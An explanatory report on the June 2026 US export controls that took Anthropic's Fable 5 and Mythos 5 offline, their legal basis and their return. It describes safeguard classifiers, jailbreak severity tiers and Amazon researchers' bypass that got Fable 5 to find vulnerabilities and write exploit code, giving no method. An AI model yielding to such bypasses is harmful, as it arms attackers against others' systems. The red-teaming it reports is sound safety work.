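# Government review of safety plans as a condition for releasing frontier AI models, compared with formal regulatory approval

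## What is a safety plan review, and what makes an approval formal?

On July 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic resumed sales of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models at the time, because US officials were satisfied with its protections against misuse. No agency had granted the company a licence to sell the model, since Congress has never passed a law providing for one.

The practice behind that decision has no official name, but "safety plan review" is a convenient label. A government examines the safeguards a developer has built and its promises about testing, monitoring and reporting, and in practice the model's release depends on the outcome. In formal approval, which is used for medicines and aircraft, a named body gives permission to market a product under a statute, against a published standard, with a record and a right of appeal. The difference also matters to people who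 use the model. When Fable 5 went offline in June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, developers who used it had automated work stop mid-task, and they had no published test to help them estimate when the model would return.

### Frontier models and the worry about software flaws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The term is loose, and the limit moves every few months. Federal officials also had trouble defining it. On July 29, when the White House was reportedly close to finishing a framework for reviewing frontier models, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the definition among the open questions.

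Much of the official worry concerns models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider read data or take over a machine, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders can repair a vulnerability once they find it, but an attacker who finds it first can break in before they know it exists. Few people are good at this work, but anyone with an account can use a model that is good at it.

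Officials grew more concerned after Anthropic warned earlier in the year that malicious hackers could use its Mythos model's skill at finding flaws to attack critical computer networks, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, cited experts who thought Mythos could exploit vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a larger claim for the later Mythos 5, ranking it above every other model at this work, and above all but the most skilled human experts. A developer's praise for its own product deserves some skepticism, but Anthropic had acted on this belief to its own disadvantage by limiting the first Mythos release to a group of key partners.

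The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the government's approach to advanced AI with its treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on export controls. This comparison makes it less surprising that an export control agency came to decide whether a chatbot could be made available.

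### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A reviewer of Fable 5 therefore has to assess how well its safeguards work, while a review of Mythos 5 depends more on who the users are.

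According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the main purpose of Fable 5's safeguards at launch was to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with the model or asking it about sensitive biological capabilities. Anthropic uses several kinds of protection because it expects each to fail sometimes. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for patterns of misuse. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and block those that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

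Honest and dishonest requests can look the same, which makes them hard to classify. Someone who asks for the security holes in a piece of code may own the code or may want to rob its owner. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing the extra refusals would frustrate users.

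A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic ranks the seriousness of jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer that the classifier would normally block but that lies inside the safety margin or only slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The June 12 controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classes that jailbreak, and every other one reported for Fable 5 by June 30, as minor, though it had an obvious interest in doing so.

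Anthropic also concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully proof against jailbreaks. If so, a reviewer has to decide how many jailbreaks, and of what kind, are tolerable. There is no agreed scale for that decision, and Anthropic writes that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act."

### Seven features of formal approval

Medicines are the usual point of comparison. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, observes that drug companies must conduct clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration, and that AI developers face no equivalent. Approval regimes differ a good deal from one another, and some are weak on one point or another, but seven features recur often enough to serve as a yardstick:

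1. Legal basis. A statute names the body that decides, describes the products it covers and forbids their sale without permission.
2. Published standard. Applicants can read beforehand what they have to show, and so can their competitors and customers.
3. Defined application. The rules list the evidence a company must file. There is a moment when the file is complete and the review begins.
4. Time limit. The agency has to answer within a set period, or at least works to a public target.
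5. Written reasons. The agency explains how the evidence meets the standard or falls short of it.
6. Appeal. Someone other than the original decision-maker can overturn the result.
7. Continuing duties with penalties. The company must go on reporting faults and keeping to its conditions after approval, and the law fixes what happens if it does not.

The seven features depend on one another. A judge hearing an appeal needs written reasons to examine, and those reasons are of little use without a standard to judge them against. None of the features makes a regime strict, however. An informal review can be harsher than a formal regime, which can approve nearly everything.

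A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress gives some idea of how such features might look for AI. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which describes the text as an early, private draft, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The bill would provide a legal basis, numerical thresholds and a role for the courts, but it would not create an approval regime, because developers could release models without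 asking anyone.

### What the government reviews instead

Under that bill, a safety plan would be a public document. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a document called a safety plan for Fable 5. The "plan" that officials reviewed combined working safeguards, including a classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report, with promises that Anthropic lists in outline: early government access to important new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. An opinion piece in Mint, *Why America's AI policy mustn't be opaque*, calls the agreements behind the reversal "largely a mystery". That seems fair about their exact terms, but not about their general content.

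Five US bodies or offices figure in these reviews:

- The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, imposed the controls on the two models and lifted them.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is Commerce's export control agency. It assesses diversion risk, the risk that a controlled item reaches a forbidden user or use.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is itself part of Commerce and now uses a longer name for the centre, as in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
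- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Under Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough for a voluntary pre-release review.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and advises the NSA's director on those decisions.

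The review of Fable 5 only weakly matches the seven features. Its legal basis was borrowed from export control rules, which Commerce applied through a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the move raised legal questions about whether such rules can govern access to an AI model at all. The government only asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied.

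Officials published no standard for Fable 5 to meet, no list of evidence to file, and no deadline. Anthropic made its case in talks. Fifteen days into the outage, Axios reported that other agencies had judged the model safe to return, that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree, and that the outcome was still unpredictable. Anthropic's published promises name no penalty for breaking them, though the company had just learned what Commerce could do if it lost confidence. Any right the company had to appeal came from export control law.

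The arrangement's one clear merit was speed. The controls lasted 18 days, during which the developer wrote a new safeguard and the government tested it.

Lutnick lifted export controls on Anthropic's models, but he described his department's work in terms that sound like formal approval. He wrote on X that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold reported. The operative wording, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was narrower. It withdrew the June 12 controls in light of BIS's evaluation of diversion risks and declared that the models no longer needed an export licence, so by June 30 Anthropic could export them without one. An export licence governs who may receive a product and does not certify that the product is safe to sell.

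### Testing without a veto, 2023 to 2026

US officials were already testing frontier models by invitation. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentions no right to delay or forbid a release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute could tell a company about an alarming finding, but the public might never hear of it, because the agreements made no provision for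 public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements also didn't cover any other frontier developers.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025, but the testing agreements remained in place. Commerce renamed the institute CAISI and, according to SSTI, directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. On May 5, 2026, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, having renegotiated the two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could measure what the underlying model could do. Tests of those versions do not show whether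 the safeguards on the public version will hold.

Two days after that announcement, Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a centre that describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government is not an independent evaluator. Within weeks, a government review did keep a model from its users, so her first criticism is out of date, but the second still applies. Nothing NIST has announced about its agreements with the five companies lets CAISI hold a model back, and Commerce relied on export controls when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

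## How were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn and allowed back?

The evidence about the episode is uneven. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters, dated June 12, June 26 and June 30, and reporters who saw copies have quoted from them. Anthropic published its own accounts on June 12 and June 30. Nearly everything else, including the content of phone calls, comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company, most of whom were on one side of the dispute.

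### Before the release

Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos in steps since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a first group of 12 US technology and financial firms, then some 40 US software companies, then an administration-approved list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials thought might be linked to China. When the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm, it did so quickly, according to a person close to the company. Officials still threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, by the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), about two weeks before they imposed any, so the idea predated Fable 5.

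According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch.

It is less clear what US officials told the company afterwards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and the government did not object. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud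 with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, adds that the Commerce Department's testing had found no significant concerns. It also notes that the June 2 executive order on voluntary reviews gave the government no official role in approving releases, so officials were free to reverse any approval they had given.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The two are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who got past Fable 5's protections might reach abilities that Anthropic meant only for the vetted partners.

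### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had put at least $13 billion into the company. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the finding reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models.

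Other accounts suggest the contact was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

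Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ mainly over how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the new model. A company source described a call at about 1 p.m. Eastern time in which officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Digital Today reported that officials took 75 minutes to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone. Three calls followed with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

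In his letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence to supply either model to any foreign destination or to a foreign national anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he seems not to have explained why he thought so. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing export control law. Anthropic also says it received no specifics.

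The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the ban also covered the company's foreign staff, so by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick apparently wanted this result. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter in effect meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, and he had acted at President Trump's direction. If that account is right, the rule about foreigners was meant to withdraw the models from Americans too.

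It is unclear who in government judged the danger. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient. The New York Times' sources said NSA officials had no part in Friday's decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These accounts could all be true if the NSA gave advice and others made the decision. Kessler, the only official here speaking on the record, said CAISI did the technical assessment. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

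### Talks in Washington

Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke with Lutnick and Cairncross several times that weekend. That Sunday, cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, which they thought would hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter had more than 100 signatories when Broadband Breakfast published *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026).

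The first round of talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. The controls were still in force, and the two sides had not agreed on a next step. On Thursday, Politico reported that they were working on a deal to restore access.

Lutnick's department led the technical discussions for the government. The NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, also took part. One of Axios' sources thought a single technical issue would normally involve far fewer agencies. For the company, Brown and the policy chief, Sarah Heck, took on more of the work as the talks became more technical. Lutnick addressed his June 12 letter to Amodei and his June 26 letter to Brown, but one source insisted that nobody had replaced Amodei.

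Many offices were involved, so outsiders couldn't easily tell who could end the shutdown. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick this question in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had given the developer a chance to pause or fix the model before issuing the order. A US official later gave Axios a partial answer to the first question. The official said Anthropic at first wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it the changes weren't good enough, and it made further fixes. The heads of the various agencies then approved one after another. On this account, the NSA had a large say in the models' return, whatever its part in their removal.

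### Mythos 5 first, then Fable 5

On June 26 Lutnick allowed the organisations on a list attached to his letter to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed under the June 12 restrictions. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

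| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Vetted partners | General public |
| Night of June 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
| From June 26 | The US organisations on Lutnick's list, as Anthropic reconnected them | Nobody |
| From July 1 | A set of US organisations, with talks under way about other partners | General public |

Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, probably because officials could choose who used it but not who used Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. Fable 5 had to wait until officials were satisfied with its protections against misuse by other users. The Pentagon and the NSA had still not agreed to its return the next day, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*.

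Foreign partners got nothing from the first step. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

The June 30 letter withdrew the controls on both models. In it, Lutnick tied the decision to promises Anthropic had made about security risks and cooperation, according to a copy seen by Reuters and cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He added that Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1 through its own apps and developer platform, and said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. The returning model was somewhat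 more cautious than before, because the new classifier diverted some routine coding and debugging to an older model.

From June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to anyone, but it restored the model only to a set of US organisations and continued to coordinate with the government about access for others, including foreign partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) oversimplified the status of Mythos 5 when it reported on July 1 that both models were available again to their respective users.

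Accounts also disagree about how long the withdrawal lasted. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the models were offline for 18 days, but that figure fits the controls better than the outage. Axios' "20-day showdown" is accurate if June 12 and July 1 both count as full days. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended after 14 days for the organisations on Lutnick's list.

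### National security or politics?

Administration officials describe the order as a last resort. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote on X that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that "Dario refused", and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic was willing to discuss the bypass but unwilling to take the models down in the meantime.

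Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the order came partly from this suspicion. That suspicion would fit Lutnick's wording about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does. But Semafor, which published the story, could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations.

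The political explanation for the shutdown starts with a contract dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. The day after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, concluded that the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

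Some of what officials told reporters supports his case. One complaint to Axios was that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof, an improved attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Neither remark has an obvious connection to software vulnerabilities.

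The New York Times' sources also called Amazon's document misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which nobody restricted, had the same capabilities that the document presented as alarming in Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because a failed safeguard matters more on a stronger model, even when the first thing it lets through is unremarkable.

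The administration was also not united against Anthropic. White House and intelligence officials had been advancing a classified contract between the company and the NSA, and Bessent had worked to bring it back into favour. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unconnected to the order. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just sat beside Trump at the G7 summit. A vendetta against Anthropic would not explain that request. OpenAI complied, whereas officials said Anthropic had not, which could explain without favouritism why the government ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI.

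Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness about security. The evidence suggests that officials felt real alarm about hacking, made worse by distrust of Anthropic. There is little evidence that the Pentagon dispute itself led to the order. Distrust was important in officials' own explanations. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access.

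## What legal power kept the models off the market?

Commerce relied on export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and know-how leaving the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the department require licences to export items with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Three days after the June 12 order, before its text was public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal basis was plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the text the next day, and lawyers who analysed its wording were more doubtful.

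### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls usually work through public lists from BIS, where anyone selling a listed item can look up which destinations need a licence. BIS can instead send an is-informed letter to a single company. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item the regulations cover. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will use or obtain the item.

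Once the letter arrives, the company must apply for an individual licence before it supplies the item to anyone the letter covers. Supplying it without one is an offence, hence the penalties Lutnick threatened. BIS told Anthropic in the letter to apply through its online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Anthropic could therefore either seek licences or persuade Commerce to send such a letter, and its talks in Washington secured the letter.

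BIS has used these letters before. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes BIS's growing use of them and mentions one that the chipmaker Nvidia received in 2025 about sales to China. They normally concern chips or chipmaking equipment going to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and public restrictions often follow. Letters appeal to BIS because they take effect quickly, without notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public comments.

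A letter of this sort works fairly well for a chip company. Nvidia knows who its buyers are and where its chips are going, so it can stop some shipments and continue the rest. Anthropic was selling accounts to the general public, which made it harder to cut off only some customers.

### The two grounds in the June 12 letter

The letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and on section 744.22(b), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The ECRA provision lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited in a Reuters report in Dawn (2026) said Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before.

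Lutnick may have cited both sections because each has a limitation. Section 744.22(b) is a quick way to bind one company, but it concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. Section 4817 isn't tied to those countries, but it includes an interagency and public notice process in subsection (b)(2)(B). In a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before identifying the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it.

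Both cited provisions apply only if there is an item that the law covers and someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Most of the legal objections are about whether Fable 5 met either condition.

### Is a model a technology, and is using it an export?

In export law, "technology" means information, such as the blueprint for a missile part, that is necessary for developing, producing or using another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter never identified the other item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition does contain the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when the drafters could not have meant chatbots.

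Commerce had come close to controlling AI models once before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Rozenshtein thinks weights are still the best fit for export law, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But Anthropic's customers never get the weights. They send prompts to a server, which runs the model and returns answers. A control on the weights alone would have reached only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

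The order could apply to customers only if using the model counted as exporting it. But BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not count as an export so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30.

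To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a restricted design to a visiting foreign colleague, for example, may need a licence. The rule applies only if there is a release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts there was one. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone does not count as one. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

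According to the essay, Commerce will probably answer with distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a model's abilities can be copied through its answers, access begins to resemble a transfer. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that is almost unreadable to people. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. It is hard to see why the rule should treat a chatbot differently because its abilities can be laboriously copied.

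Rozenshtein raises a cleverer argument, which treats the models' answers as the technology. Working exploit code might be "information necessary" for developing hacking tools that the EAR already control, and the user plainly receives it. This argument comes closest to what officials said they feared. But the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and it named no controlled items that the answers would help anyone build. Dangerous answers also wouldn't justify cutting foreigners off from harmless ones unless the safeguards couldn't separate the two. On this theory, then, the order's legality depended on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

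The EAR also exclude software that is already widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception. That would be a problem for Commerce with Fable 5, because if giving people access to the model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released it to the general public on June 9. Still, a court might decide that a service is not "disseminated" while its owner controls every account. The exception would help Anthropic much less with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

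In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when the June controls ended. Critics of the order infer that BIS lacked this power, since the House saw a need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law. The old advisory opinions are better evidence because they give BIS's own reading of its rules.

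### A worldwide order under a rule about named countries

Section 744.22 names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries in two other groups, but the order applied worldwide. A hospital in Norway needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence unit. A Norwegian working in Boston also needed one, unless she was a lawful resident.

This argument has some merit. The rule covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales, and a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to use Fable 5 would be unlikely to sign up under his own name from Beijing and might well use an account in Norway. Congress also took the underlying danger seriously. BIS noted when it wrote the military-intelligence controls that ECRA lists foreign military intelligence services alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported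 hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

But almost any good online tool could reach a spy through a third country. If that possibility is enough to justify a licence requirement, the list of countries in section 744.22 does very little to limit the rule. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

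### The government's side

Commerce has not published a legal defence of the order, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. The Cato Institute, which objects to the order on rule-of-law grounds, acknowledged that the administration might have a clearer explanation it had not yet shared. The fullest official account is BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

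According to S&P Global, Kessler said the letter needed no interagency review because an is-informed letter is not a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their sign-off to tell a company that it must apply for one. This seems a fair account of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't answer the question in the June 18 letter about the process for identifying an emerging technology under section 4817. That gap matters if Commerce needed section 4817 to justify the order's worldwide reach, but not if section 744.22(b) was enough by itself.

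Members of both parties were unhappy with the method. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement, and fellow Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier model releases but did not accept that more regulation "equates to more national security".

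He also acknowledged that the letter had strengthened the government's bargaining position. When asked whether anyone could compel the next developer to join the voluntary review the president ordered in June, he replied that developers had now seen what could happen to those who stayed away, because BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

The government could also argue that it had no better tool. Just Security's article suggests that Commerce may have little choice but to send one-off private orders unless the administration accepts broader AI safety rules. The obvious alternative was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions, and some sanctions on Russia already cover cloud services. But IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", and the Harvard essay argues that it would have been an even weaker legal basis.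 Mayer Brown proposes a more orderly route within export law. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in a holding category known as 0Y521, so that every developer would know the threshold. In June, though, officials wanted a model withdrawn the same day, and BIS had not published any such features.

### What procedure did Commerce owe Anthropic?

The government had few procedural obligations when it used export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires agencies to invite public comment on most new rules and to give at least brief reasons when they refuse an application. It also lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) removes nearly all of these safeguards by exempting export control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and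 hearings, and from its entire chapter on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)).

The two exceptions both concern penalties. The rather odd result is that a company is entitled to a hearing only if it defies an is-informed letter, in which case the hearing must come before Commerce can fine it.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, and the National Academies observed that no other major export control statute shielded Commerce from judicial review under the APA. Congress softened that earlier exemption with a declaration, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it intended the public to have a meaningful chance to comment on new export controls where practicable. ECRA's section 4821 has no such declaration. It requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but a private letter to one company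 does not amend the EAR.

People have long tried to improve export control procedures. In June 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body on agency procedure, adopted *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Pinkert and Blanford analysed reform proposals under the old act in *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*.

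Part 756 of the EAR lets a person directly harmed by a BIS action appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, and the action normally stays in force during the appeal. In June that official was Kessler. Anthropic would have had to ask him to overrule a letter from his own bureau that his superior, Lutnick, had signed. The company appears to have gone straight to negotiation.

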